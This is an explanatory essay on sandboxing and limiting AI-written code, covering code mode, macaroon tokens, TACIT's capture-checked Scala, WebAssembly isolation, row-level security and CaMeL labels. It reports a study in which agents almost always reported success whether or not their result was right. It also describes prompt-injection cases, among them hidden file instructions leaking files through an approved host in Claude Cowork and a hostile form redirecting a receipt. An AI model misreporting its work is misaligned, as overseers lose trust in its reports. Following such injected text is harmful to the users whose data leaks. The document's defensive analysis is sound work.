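Varda and Pai prefer functions to filtered network access because the boundary is clear to both the supervisor and the model. With a filter, the supervisor has trouble telling which traffic a service needs, and the model has trouble predicting which requests the filter will block. The loader also holds the API keys, so the program has none to leak. Cloudflare warns developers not to return a key in an operation's result, because that would defeat this protection.

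Varda and Pai call their approach "code mode". It builds on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Normally a model calls MCP tools one at a time and reads each result before making the next call. In code mode, software converts the tool descriptions into TypeScript functions, and the model writes one program that calls them. Intermediate results stay in the program, which saves time and tokens. Varda and Pai also find that agents can handle more tools, and more complex ones, this way. They suggest that models have seen far more real code than tool calls in training, but they publish no figures.

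Automatic conversion copies each tool as it is, including parameters that the program should not control, so the designer still has to decide what belongs in the broker. It can also produce types that constrain very little, such as the result types in the documentation example, which allow a field of any name with any content.

### A token that several services can check

An object reference works only inside its own runtime. If the shop's broker has to pass a limited right to a separate service, such as one that handles all payments for a group of shops, it needs something it can send in a message. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a token for this purpose. The design builds on web cookies, which are easy to adopt but also easy to steal, and usually carry broad authority. A macaroon is a cookie with conditions, called caveats, which any holder can add but not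 remove.

The mechanism is a chain of HMACs. An HMAC is a short code computed from a key and a text. Nobody can compute it without the key, or work back from the code to the key. Suppose the payment service and the broker share a secret key *k*. The broker computes:

```
s0 = HMAC(k,  "refund-token-7")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "order = 4417")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "cents <= 10000")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 2026-10-07 18:00")
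```

The token consists of the four texts and `s3`. To narrow it further, a holder computes `HMAC(s3, "cents <= 5000")`, adds that text to the token and replaces `s3` with the new code. To remove the time limit, a holder would need `s2`, which isn't in the token. The payment service recomputes the chain from *k*, compares the last code with the one in the token and checks each condition against the request. A holder who narrows a token must pass on only the narrower one.

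*CAPMAS* (2026) uses macaroons between agents. An orchestrator agent limits its token to the "Projects" domain and gives it to a manager agent, which further limits it to reading and gives it to a database agent. Each limits the token without contacting a server, whereas the usual web standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, needs a request to an authorization server at every step.

Since the same key creates and checks macaroons, any service that can check one can also issue one that carries no conditions. The shop could accept this between its own systems but not with an outside payment company. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for identifying agents across organisations, also describes macaroons as suitable for simple cases within a single trust domain. Biscuit, a newer kind of token, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to issue one.

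*AIP* also objects that caveats are too simple to express time limits, budgets or constraints on a tool's parameters. This seems too strong for time limits and parameters, since Birgisson and colleagues allow arbitrary caveats, and a service can enforce `cents <= 10000` if its developers program it to. Budgets are harder because using a token doesn't change it, so the payment service has to keep the running total, as the broker did.

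Unlike a stub, a token can also leak, as a key can. One remedy, a standard called DPoP, ties the token to a second key that the sender must prove it holds. Silverlock points out, however, that the proof covers a request's type and address but not its body, which usually contains a refund's amount. According to *ZeroGate* (2026), Biscuit's documentation describes a tighter restriction, in which the holder can limit a token to a single request by including a hash of that request's body. A token for a refund of 162 euros would then not work for any other amount.

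In the shop, the refund program can hold a stub instead of a token, while the broker keeps the token and narrows it for each payment.

### Capabilities that the compiler checks

Stubs and tokens stop a forbidden action when the program attempts it. TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), which Odersky and colleagues built on the Scala 3 programming language, uses a compiler to reject some programs before they run. Any agent that supports MCP can connect to TACIT and send it pieces of Scala code. TACIT runs each piece only if it compiles, and the code can reach files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's library.

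TACIT relies on capture sets, which are lists of capabilities inside a type. In the paper's example, a function that writes a string to the file `f` has this type:

`String ->{f} Unit`

The function takes a string, returns nothing useful and may use `f`. The part in braces is the capture set. It must include every capability the function could use, and it may include some the function never uses. The compiler works out most of these sets and rejects code that uses a capability missing from its declared type.

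In the refund program, a function that calls `job.refund` would have the type `Int ->{job} Receipt`. A function that formats a receipt could have the type `Receipt -> String`, which has no capture set, so the function is pure. A reviewer can tell from the type alone that it cannot issue a refund.

Types can also limit how long the program keeps a capability. The shop could offer `RefundJob` only inside a block of code:

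```scala
def withRefundJob[T](block: RefundJob^ => T): T
```

The `^` marks a tracked capability. The library creates the job, passes it to the block and invalidates it when the block ends. A program might try to keep the job for later:

```scala
val later = withRefundJob { job =>
  () => job.refund(5000)
}
later()
```

The block returns a small function that would refund 50 euros after the job should have ended. The function's type has to refer to `job`, but the result type `T` applies outside the block, where `job` doesn't exist, so the compiler rejects the program. It also rejects attempts to get `job` out of the block in a list or an outside variable. With a stub, the broker would have to catch the late call at run time.

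TACIT's own library uses blocks for access to files, commands and hosts, through functions such as `requestFileSystem(root)`, where the agent's code supplies the folder. The type ensures that access ends with the block, but the library has to restrict which folders the agent may request. For this reason, `withRefundJob` doesn't let the agent's code supply an order number.

None of this would help if a program could get around the types. Odersky and colleagues therefore require capability safety, meaning that a program can't forge a capability or hide from the compiler that it needs one. They also require capability completeness, meaning that capabilities control every effect that matters for safety, except those the system can contain at run time. Full Scala has neither property, because a type cast can hide that a value holds `job`, and a call to an ordinary library can open a file without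 any capability.

Safe mode, a restricted form of the language, closes these gaps with six rules:

1. No unchecked type casts or pattern matches.
2. Nothing from the module `caps.unsafe`.
3. No `@unchecked` annotations, which switch off compiler checks.
4. No reflection, which lets a program inspect and call its own parts while it runs.
5. Capture checking always on, including for changes to data, along with strict checks for missing values.
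6. No global objects or functions unless they are safe themselves.

The software company VirtusLab notes that a program in safe mode cannot even print its result. Every useful effect therefore has to come from a trusted library. The library's developers mark such code `@assumeSafe`, which exempts it from safe mode's rules and makes them responsible for its safety. Agents can't use this annotation. Scala's *Safe Mode* gives the example of a mail function that asks the user for confirmation before it sends anything. A developer could also use the annotation to expose `runQuery`, and every program that used it would compile.

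Capture sets don't limit amounts, so the broker's checks are still needed. Odersky and colleagues state that their method does not aim to guarantee correct results, and a program that omits the discount still compiles. The compiler can't check commands that the program starts, so the researchers also recommend a sandbox.

The trusted computing base, meaning all the code that must work correctly for the rules to hold, includes the Scala compiler, TACIT's library and the runtime. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the underlying type system, but not yet a proof that safe mode works as promised. In April 2026, safe mode was available only in nightly builds of the compiler, according to VirtusLab. Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* still lists capture checking as experimental, though its developers expect to stabilise it soon.

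### Can agents write such programs, and at what cost?

Little Scala code with capture checking exists for models to learn from, so an agent might do worse in TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. They gave the same functions to three models, once as tool calls and once as Scala methods, and ran each task ten times. (They tested separately whether TACIT keeps secrets from leaking.) These are the shares of tasks that the models solved:

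| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, TACIT | Retail, tool calls | Retail, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

TACIT scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 points. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools. This five-issue difference could easily be chance. Odersky and colleagues suspect that coding work depends more on shell commands, which are less natural to express through their library.

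They attribute the gains on τ²-bench to structured results and to the compiler's error messages. The test can't confirm this because it changed two things at once: the models wrote programs instead of making separate calls, and they wrote them in safe Scala. Writing programs may help by itself, as Varda and Pai believe. The airline and retail methods, as printed in the paper, also contain no blocks or tracked types. The library in the SWE-bench test does, and the score on that test fell slightly. So the results show that models can work in safe Scala without losing much, but they are weaker evidence of how well models handle capture sets.

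Compiler errors caused little delay. Depending on the model and domain, 0.32% to 7.93% of the pieces of code needed a retry, and those took 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest rate, on the airline tasks. Many of the recurring errors were unrelated to permissions. For example, models failed to handle missing values, or wrote a price such as "$50" in a string where Scala treats the dollar sign as the start of a variable.

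The reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala. Each τ²-bench domain took a few hundred more lines, roughly as many as the JSON tool descriptions they replaced. Odersky and colleagues suggest that agents can help write the domain-specific code, since people review it before any agent uses it.

However, those few hundred lines mirror existing tools one for one. In the retail domain, `returnDeliveredOrderItems` still accepts any order number. A shop that wants `RefundJob` also has to set the order and card in advance, write the code that keeps the running total, and handle repeated calls. The interface takes fewer than ten lines. Most of the work goes into functions like `reserve`, where a mistake can cost the shop money even if the compiler has thoroughly checked the agent's program.

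## Calculation: running code that needs no access

A program that calculates the refund on order 4417 needs the prices of the two returned items and the discount. If trusted code looks these up and passes them in, the program doesn't have to open a file or contact a service. A calculation receives its inputs as values and returns a value, so it can run without being granted any permissions.

Code like this is a pure function, meaning that its only effect is to return a result computed from its inputs. In Python, with amounts in cents, it could be:

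```python
def refund_due(prices, discount_percent):
    return sum(prices) * (100 - discount_percent) // 100

refund_due([6000, 12000], 10)   # 16200
```

A real shop would have more rules, for shipping costs or damaged goods, but the program would still only turn some numbers into another number. But nobody has read the code, so the shop can't assume the function is pure. A function named `refund_due` might also send the order to a stranger, so something has to enforce the empty grant.

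### An empty process

With process restriction, the launcher removes everything that a calculation can do without:

```
prlimit --cpu=2 --as=268435456 \
  bwrap --unshare-all --clearenv \
    --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
    --ro-bind refund.py /refund.py \
    /usr/bin/python3 /refund.py < order.json
```

`--unshare-all` cuts the program off from the network and from other processes. `--clearenv` deletes the environment variables, which often contain keys. The program can read the system's software and its own code, but it can't open any other files. The shell opens `order.json` and passes the open file to the program, which prints its result.

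`prlimit` allows two seconds of processor time and 256 megabytes of memory. A program that sleeps uses no processor time, so the launcher also needs a limit on elapsed time. The processor and memory limits apply to each process separately, so a program that starts a hundred others can use a hundred times the memory. Linux control groups can cap the total.

### A module with no imports

WebAssembly is a low-level code format that many languages can compile to. Its designers made it for browsers, but it also runs on servers. A program in this format is called a module, and it cannot make system calls. According to W3C's *Introduction* (2026) to version 3.0 of the standard, a module can reach the outside only through functions that the host, the software running it, supplies for import. Here is a complete module that takes 10% off an amount:

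```wat
(module
  (func (export "refund") (param $cents i32) (result i32)
    local.get $cents
    i32.const 90
    i32.mul
    i32.const 100
    i32.div_u))
```

A module that imports nothing can only compute, even if it has 10,000 lines. Software can check the import list without running the code.

Modules that need files, a network connection, a clock or random numbers usually get them through WASI, a companion standard. In its newer versions, each of these is a separate import that the host can leave out. Code running under WASI therefore has no ambient authority, according to WASI's *Security*.

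Checking imports is less reliable in other languages. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) describes a platform for AI workflows that relied on such a check and ran on BEAM, Erlang's virtual machine. On BEAM, a program can join two harmless pieces of text into the name of a network library and call that library without importing it. The paper lists four other ways around the check, such as loading new code while the program runs.

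WebAssembly has no instruction that looks up a function by its name. McCann therefore compiles each workflow step to a module, and a gate compares the module's imports with a list of permitted functions before the step runs. The gate rejects any module that imports a WASI function. In tests on four modules, the check took about 40 microseconds.

Some of the permitted functions, such as `directive_http_request`, only add a description of a request to a list, despite their names. After the module finishes, a trusted interpreter checks each description and carries out the ones it accepts. The trusted computing base consists of the WebAssembly runtime, the permitted functions, the list of those functions, the gate and the interpreter. McCann's proofs, which no proof assistant has checked, assume that all five work correctly.

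A module with no access can still cause harm if the host acts on what it returns. *Turn*, a programming language for agents, uses modules with no imports to prepare requests to AI providers. Each module returns a web address and headers, with a placeholder for the key, and the host fills in the key and sends the request. *Turn* (2026) concludes that the modules cannot leak credentials, but that is true only if the host also checks the address. Otherwise a hostile module could return an attacker's address, and the host would send the key there.

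The number of functions a program imports is also a poor measure of its access. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) presents a system that compiles model-written Rust to WebAssembly and gives it a single function, `CALL`, which takes the name of a service endpoint, its arguments and a READ or WRITE label. `CALL` resembles the `callApi` operation from the previous section, and the host has to decide whether to allow each call.

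Agents often write Python or JavaScript, which usually need an interpreter. Akamai's *An AI agent sandbox for agents that write and run code* advertises a preview product that runs both languages in a restricted runtime inside a WebAssembly sandbox, with no outbound network access by default. In such a setup, the import list describes what the interpreter needs, which may be more than the calculation needs.

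### Purity as a type

An empty process or module isolates everything inside it. The language approach can isolate a few lines within a larger program, which Odersky and colleagues call local purity. In TACIT, where types record the capabilities a function can use, trusted code can insist on receiving a pure function:

```scala
def calculate(order: Order, f: Order -> Int): Int = f(order)

calculate(order, o => o.returnedCents * 90 / 100)    // accepted
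calculate(order, o => { job.refund(5000); 16200 })   // rejected
```

The type `Order -> Int` has no capture set, so `calculate` accepts only functions that hold no capabilities. The rejected function returns the right amount but also pays out 50 euros. The compiler finds `job` in the function's capture set and rejects the program before it runs. The rest of the program can still hold `job` and use it to pay. Odersky and colleagues use local purity mainly for computing on secret data, but it suits any calculation.

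Haskell has long separated pure functions from functions with outside effects. *Safe Haskell* describes a restricted mode of GHC, the language's main compiler, that closes loopholes such as `unsafePerformIO`, which disguises an effect as a pure value. It also warns that compiling a program can launch arbitrary processes, for example through a setting for a custom preprocessor. So the shop should also compile an agent's code inside a sandbox.

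The two approaches work well together. HaskellWiki's *Safely running untrusted Haskell code* describes a program that evaluates expressions from strangers. It checks the expression's type, allows only trusted modules, and runs the code in a throwaway process with operating-system limits on time and memory. It returns only the first 2,048 characters of the result, because a pure expression can produce endless output.

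### What an empty grant leaves open

A pure function can run forever. Ezyang (2012) points out that programs that pass Safe Haskell's checks can still hang. At that time, even Haskell's command for stopping a thread failed on some infinite loops. TACIT's types don't limit time or memory either. Odersky and colleagues leave out-of-memory errors, like other exceptions, to be handled at run time.

Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly modules, can stop a loop in two ways. With "fuel", the host gives the module a budget that its instructions use up, and the same program with the same inputs and budget normally stops at the same point. With "epochs", the host advances a counter, for example once a second, and interrupts the module at a set count. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* reports a slowdown of around 10% with epochs, which is less than with fuel. But with epochs, a calculation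 close to the limit may finish on one run and fail on the next. Fuel is the better choice for the shop because its stopping point is repeatable and refund calculations are so short that the slowdown hardly matters.

Memory needs its own limit. According to Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution*, if a module doesn't declare a maximum, its memory is treated as unlimited, and it can keep allocating more until the machine runs out.

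An empty grant also doesn't protect secrets among the inputs. If the broker passes in the whole customer record, a sealed process can return the card number as part of its result. All 16 digits would fit in a text field such as "reason for refund", or in a 64-bit integer. The broker should therefore pass in only the prices and the discount. It can also limit leaks by restricting the result. If it accepts only a whole number of cents from 0 to 19,800, one result can reveal little more than four digits.

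Displaying text can also cause trouble, unlike displaying a plain number of cents. Wasmtime's *Security* warns that printed text may contain control sequences that make some terminals write files or execute commands.

Timing is harder to control. A program with access to a secret number could finish at once if a digit is odd and wait a second if it is even, and anyone who can measure the delay learns which it is. Odersky and colleagues exclude such channels from TACIT's guarantees. W3C also warns of side channels in the hardware, because WebAssembly runs directly on the host's processor. In a Spectre attack, the attacker uses small differences in timing to infer the contents of memory that the attacking code may not read. Wasmtime has some protections against Spectre, but its developers describe the problem as a subject of ongoing research.

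Withholding the clock makes such measurements harder for the module, though someone outside can still time the run. If the refund calculation receives no secrets, its running time can reveal little. Spectre could still expose the payment key if the module shares a process with it, so the broker should run the module in a separate process.

### The right permissions and the wrong amount

If the agent forgets the discount and writes `return sum(prices)`, the function returns 180 euros instead of 162. It is still pure, needs no imports, and finishes well within its limits. Neither approach catches the error, because neither includes any information about what the shop owes.

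In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) tested how well agents follow business rules when they write their own code. They built a fictional company in Odoo, a widely used system for managing sales, stock, purchasing and staff. The agent's only tool was a command line, where it wrote scripts and ran them against the live system. It had the database credentials and basic examples of five Odoo data models, but no full documentation.

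In one task, a customer needed 40 chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and another needed 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The agent had to allocate stock, have the remaining chairs made and keep a gross margin of at least 25%. Afterwards, separate software compared the database with the correct end state.

On ten easy tasks, such as creating a sales order or choosing the cheapest vendor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80%. The researchers then tested it and GPT-5 on 20 tasks of increasing difficulty, and performance broke down as they added constraints. GPT-5's business plans were as good as Claude's or better, but it made more mistakes in its calls to Odoo and scored lower. Ivanov and colleagues describe four kinds of error:

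- The code didn't implement the rule. Under a policy of buying only from American vendors, the agent looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in the vendors' names, although Odoo stores a country code for each vendor.
- The agent invented a fact. It decided that LED boards with water damage must be in a fridge, searched for a "fridge" location, found nothing and assumed that the boards were already gone.
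- The agent dropped a rule. A policy required days off to be consecutive, and it scheduled them separately.
- The agent almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right.

The agent made all of these errors using access it already had. Odoo returned an error when a script misspelled a field, but not when it broke a company policy. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that training on code makes this worse, because it teaches models to assume a task has succeeded if the script runs.

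The study is small, and both models date from 2025, so newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. The missing documentation also made the tasks harder than they would be in a well-prepared company. Even so, the shop shouldn't accept a program's own report that the amount is correct.

### Checking the amount

The simplest check is an upper bound: the broker could refuse to refund more than the 198 euros the customer paid for the whole order. This would stop a refund of 16,200 euros but not one of 180. The broker should instead use what the customer paid for the returned items, 54 euros for one and 108 for the other. The bound is then 162 euros, which stops the refund of 180. If the order system recorded the price paid for each item, the broker can add up these prices without knowing any discount rules.

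An upper bound doesn't catch a refund that is too low. If the program applied the discount twice, it would return 145.80 euros, and the customer would lose 16.20 euros.

Trusted code can recompute the refund and compare the two amounts, which catches refunds that are too large or too small. For order 4417 this takes a single addition, so the shop could use that result and skip the AI-written calculation. An independent check is more useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to verify. In the chair task, a few lines of code could confirm that a plan meets the deadlines, budgets and margin, but confirming that no cheaper plan exists would be much harder.

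The shop could also have an agent write a second program and compare the results, but both programs may leave out the same discount if they come from the same instructions. Running the same program twice repeats the mistake, but if the run is repeatable, it lets an auditor confirm later that a recorded amount came from a particular program and its inputs. WebAssembly programs are repeatable with limited exceptions, according to WebAssembly's *Security*. To remove the exceptions, Wasmtime's developers recommend withholding real clocks, standardising the values that stand for invalid numbers, and using fuel instead of epochs.

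If the shop plans to use a program many times, it can test it before the first refund. A property test generates many inputs and checks a rule that must hold for all of them, so nobody has to work out the right answer for each. One such rule is that a customer who returns everything gets back exactly what they paid:

```python
for order in random_orders(1000):
    assert refund_due(order.prices, order.discount) == order.paid
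```

If the program omits the discount, it refunds 220 euros for all three items of order 4417 instead of 198, and the test fails. Another useful rule is that refunds for items returned one at a time must not add up to more than the refund for returning them together. Two items at 1.05 euros each with 10% off cost 1.89 euros together, but a program that rounds each refund up from 94.5 to 95 cents refunds 1.90 euros.

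Pure functions are easy to test because the tests need no database or mock payment service. But hostile code could pass a thousand tests and still return a wrong amount for one set of prices.

### Repeating the check at payment

A program can contain all of these checks and still skip them before it asks for money. The order may also change after the calculation, for example if another clerk refunds one of the items while the program waits for a manager. So the broker has to check the amount itself when it pays:

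```js
async function checkAmount({ orderId, returnedItems }, cents) {
  const paid = await amountPaid(orderId, returnedItems);
  const refunded = await amountRefunded(orderId, returnedItems);
  if (!Number.isSafeInteger(cents) || cents <= 0 ||
      cents > paid - refunded) {
    throw new Error("Invalid refund amount");
  }
}
```

Both amounts come from the shop's records. The staff who received the parcel supply the list of returned items, and the broker fixes it in advance along with the order number. If the program could supply the list, it could add the third item and raise the limit to 198 euros.

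The broker calls `checkAmount` in `refund`, in `askManager` and in the `pay` function of an approved refund. The call in `askManager` stops the request for 180 euros before a manager sees it. The call in `pay` is needed because hours may have passed since the approval.

`checkAmount` only reads records and should never change them. OpenJML, a tool that checks Java programs against written specifications, likewise requires methods used in a check to leave the program's state unchanged. If `checkAmount` also added the refund to the order's running total, the broker would count the 162 euros twice, once when the program asks the manager and again when the broker pays. The broker should update the total only when it pays, in the same uninterrupted step as the final check.

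A purchasing operation in Odoo could enforce the rule about American vendors in the same way, by reading the vendor's country code before it places an order. Ivanov and colleagues accept that such guardrails will remain important in the near term, but object that each one fixes a single kind of failure, and they expect general methods to outperform them eventually. Adding the checks would take the shop little work, because only a few of its operations move money, and a check inside one of them applies to every program that calls it, whichever model wrote the program.

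## Data access: which records the program sees and where they can go

The refund program needs a few prices, a discount and a list of returned items. The shop's database also holds the customer's address and card details, and every other customer's orders. The shop has to decide which of these records the program may read and where it may send what it has read, because permission to read a record doesn't include permission to pass it on.

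*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. The assistant reads the records, may send them to an outside service for processing, shares a draft with a second agent and delivers the result. Each step moves data to a new recipient, so each needs its own permission.

### A database password or one order

Under process restriction, the program gets a connection to the order database and writes its own queries:

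```sql
SELECT cents, returned FROM items
WHERE order_id = 4417;
```

The sandbox checks only that the connection goes to the right host. If the agent leaves out the second line, the program reads the items of every order the shop has taken. A proxy that adds the password keeps the program from stealing it, but the database still answers any query the account is allowed to run.

With the broker's `readOrder`, the program has no query to get wrong. In the Cloudflare version of the broker, the method could be:

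```js
async readOrder() {
  const order = await loadOrder(this.ctx.props.orderId);
  return {
    discountPercent: order.discountPercent,
    items: order.items.map(({ cents, returned }) => ({ cents, returned })),
  };
}
```

As in `refund`, the order number comes from the grant. The method also builds its answer field by field, because returning `order` itself would give the program the customer's address, the text of the comments box and any field that a developer adds later. The refund program doesn't need the comments, and they could carry a prompt injection to any model that reads the program's output.

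An operation like this answers only one question. A program that looks for patterns in returned goods may need dozens of different queries, and nobody can list them in advance. For that kind of work, the database can limit which rows the program sees.

### Row-level security

With row-level security, an administrator attaches a condition to a table, and the database applies it to every query that certain accounts run. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the shop could write:

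```sql
ALTER TABLE items ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY granted_orders ON items
  FOR SELECT TO refund_programs
  USING (order_id IN (
    SELECT g.order_id FROM program_grants g
    WHERE g.account = current_user));

GRANT SELECT (order_id, cents, returned) ON items TO refund_programs;
```

Trusted code creates a database account for each run, adds it to the group `refund_programs` and records its order number in the table `program_grants`. The program's account can read that table but not change it. If the program queries all items without a filter, PostgreSQL returns the three items of order 4417. The last line of the example limits the columns, which the row policy does not do.

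This makes a general operation such as `runQuery` much less dangerous, but an administrator has to close several gaps. The owner of a table bypasses its policies by default, and many applications connect as the owner. Each table needs its own policy, so a policy on `items` doesn't protect `customers`. A view (a stored query that behaves like a table) normally reads the underlying tables with its owner's rights, so it can expose rows that the policy hides.

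Many applications use a simpler policy that compares each row with a session setting, such as the current order number. That works if trusted code writes all the queries, but a program that writes its own SQL can usually change the setting to another order's number and read that order's rows.

### Combining the program's rights with the user's

The program's access should also depend on the clerk's own rights. If it can read orders she can't, she could use it to see them, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Giving the program all of her rights would give it far too many. It is safer to allow an action only if both the program and the user have the right to perform it.

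Snowflake, a company that hosts databases and applications built on them, implements a version of this rule. An application on its platform can run with owner's rights, which means every query uses the role that created the application. In Snowflake's example, that role can read the payroll, so anyone who opens the application may see the payroll too, including people who have no access to it elsewhere.

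Caller's rights create the opposite problem. The developer's code sends queries with the rights of the person who opened the application, and it receives the results. If an administrator opens the application, the code could copy tables or grant privileges to other people, which the developer could not do with their own rights. In an AI-written application, the agent may have written that code after reading hostile text.

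Snowflake therefore restricts caller's rights. By default, an application can't use its caller's rights at all. An administrator has to give the application's role a caller grant, for example:

```sql
GRANT CALLER SELECT ON VIEW shop.refund_orders TO ROLE refund_app;
```

This caller grant lets the application read the view only on behalf of a clerk who already has access. Broader caller grants cover all reads in a database, or every privilege the caller holds on an object. Snowflake advises using the broadest kind sparingly, because it can include privileges that the administrator didn't anticipate.

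If the clerk can read every order and the application has a caller grant for a view of every order, the intersection of their permissions still lets the program read them all. One of the two sets has to be specific to the task. In Silverlock's model, that set is the task template, which the system intersects with the rights of the user and of the agent service before the run starts. A refund template would permit access to one order, the clerk's request would specify order 4417, and her own rights would determine whether she may have it handled.

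### How two permitted steps become a leak

Even a program that can read only the records it needs can misuse them. Snowflake warns that an application can store its caller's data or write it to a log that other people can read. The application can also use SQL to send data to an outside service, regardless of its network settings.

Suppose the shop lets a program read today's returns and email customers about them. Both permissions are reasonable, but the program could use them to read one customer's address and email it to another customer. Checking the read and the email separately would miss this, because the broken rule is about where the program can send data after reading it.

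*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes access control as a yes-or-no decision. An agent that deploys software, for example, must be allowed to read a secret key but should be able to send it only to the deployment service. Permission to read the key doesn't limit where the agent can send it. Odersky and colleagues make the same objection to sandboxes. An agent can read a private file through one permitted call and send it to a cloud-hosted model through another without crossing the sandbox's boundary.

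As their example suggests, data can also go to the company that runs the agent's model, which is easy to overlook. The agent usually reads what a program prints, so the company receives that text. A program with no network access can therefore leak a customer's data by printing it.

An outside party told Anthropic about a flaw in Claude Cowork that let files leak through an approved host. The product's allowlist included Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to work. Hidden instructions in a file in the user's folder could make Claude send other files from that folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because the API was an approved destination.

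The sandbox worked as designed. The approved host accepted file uploads to any customer's account, and approving the host allowed those uploads along with all its other functions. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations.

Anthropic's fix was a proxy in Cowork's virtual machine that forwards only requests carrying that machine's own session token. Anthropic's servers could not make this check because a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer. The shop's payment proxy already provides similar protection by overwriting the authorization header on every request, so the program can't use that header to act through someone else's account.

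### Closing the exits after a sensitive read

A simple way to prevent such leaks is to close outgoing routes once the program has read something sensitive. Silverlock calls his version the "Trust Ratchet", because permissions can only shrink during a task. He gives the example of an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night. Once the agent has read the ledgers, it can no longer send anything to the processor or to outside support, but it can still post a summary to the finance team.

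The trusted code first holds back the ledger data, then tells every component that enforces the rules to adopt the narrower permissions. It releases the data only after all of them have confirmed, so if one fails to respond, the agent gets no data. Restoring a lost permission requires someone to authorise a new task, and any protected data that enters the new task keeps its restrictions.

The ratchet works with any language because it does not depend on what the program does with the data. But it also blocks harmless actions. A program that had read an order could no longer look up an exchange rate, even though the lookup would reveal nothing. The ratchet also does not prevent data from leaking through the route that remains open. For example, the summary for the finance team might contain whole rows of the ledger.

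### CaMeL: a label on every value

Information-flow control is more precise because it follows individual values. Each value carries a label, and anything computed from it inherits that label. Labels can protect confidentiality, by limiting who receives a value, and integrity, by keeping untrusted values out of important decisions. The classical form uses ordered levels such as "public" and "secret". *SPA* (2026) explains that other systems record a value's sources and authorised readers, which lets them express more rules but makes their security depend on the policy that someone writes for each tool.

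If a program computes *c* from *a* and *b*, these richer labels combine as follows:

```
sources(c) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)
readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)
```

A value is as untrusted as its worst source, and only people who may read both inputs may read the result.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies such labels to programs that a model writes. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works:

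1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, and no outside data, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value came from.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against a policy for that tool. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

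The first and third steps come from an earlier design by Willison. They prevent hostile text from adding steps to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads that text. But hostile text can still change the values the program uses.

Suppose the clerk asks for a receipt to go to the email address on the return form. CaMeL's program could look like this:

```python
order = read_order()
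form = read_return_form()
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the email address for the receipt in this form", form,
    output_schema=EmailStr)
send_email(recipient=address, body=f"Your refund: {order}")
```

A stranger who knows the order number could have filled in the form with his own address. The program is exactly what the clerk asked for, but it would send the customer's order to the stranger.

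The labels prevent this. The authorised readers of `order` are the shop's staff and the address in the customer's account, and the email's text inherits that list. CaMeL's policies are Python functions, so the rule could be, in simplified form:

```python
def may_send_email(recipient, body):
    if recipient.value in body.readers:
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("This address may not receive the order")
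```

The receipt goes out if the address on the form matches the one in the account. CaMeL's labels describe who may read a value. CaMeL calls them "capabilities", but they don't give anyone access to the value, as a capability in the sense of an unforgeable reference would.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that each policy can use only the current call and the origin of that call's arguments. A rule about the order of events, such as "send a receipt only after the payment", needs another mechanism.

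The protection can also fail when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several agents that each ran CaMeL. One agent correctly treated a database entry as untrusted, but then included it in a request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction. They fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels on the data. In their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and none with the separate channels.

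### TACIT's wrapper for confidential data

TACIT, the Scala system that checks capabilities in types, takes a different approach to the same problem. CaMeL labels values and watches them while the program runs. TACIT puts a confidential value in a container called `Classified` and has the compiler check any code that works on the contents:

```scala
val order: Classified[Order] = readOrder()

val due = order.map(o => o.returnedCents * 90 / 100)      // accepted
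order.map(o => sendEmail("someone@example", o.address))   // rejected
println(due)                       // the agent sees Classified(****)
```

Like `calculate` in the previous section, `map` accepts only pure functions, so the compiler rejects the second call, which tries to send an email. The result of an accepted function goes into a new container.

When the program prints `due`, TACIT sends only masked text to the agent and shows 16200 in the user's own terminal. Odersky and colleagues treat the agent's model as untrusted, and the masking keeps the amount out of its conversation. If the user asks a follow-up question, the agent can write more code that works on the value, which is still in its container.

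A confidential value usually has to leave its container eventually. The library's `reveal` method takes it out, but requires a permission that the agent's code does not hold. In the shop, the broker's `refund` could accept a `Classified[Int]` and open it itself, so the agent would arrange a refund without learning the amount.

A pure function can do arithmetic, but summarising a complaint needs a language model. TACIT lets the program send a classified text to a second model, whose answer comes back in a container. The developers assume that this second model is trustworthy. It should run locally, have no tools and keep nothing from one request to the next. If the shop used a hosted service that stores its inputs, the service would have a copy of the complaint, even though the compiler had accepted the program. Hostile text could trick the trusted model into writing a false summary, but it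 couldn't make the model send the summary anywhere.

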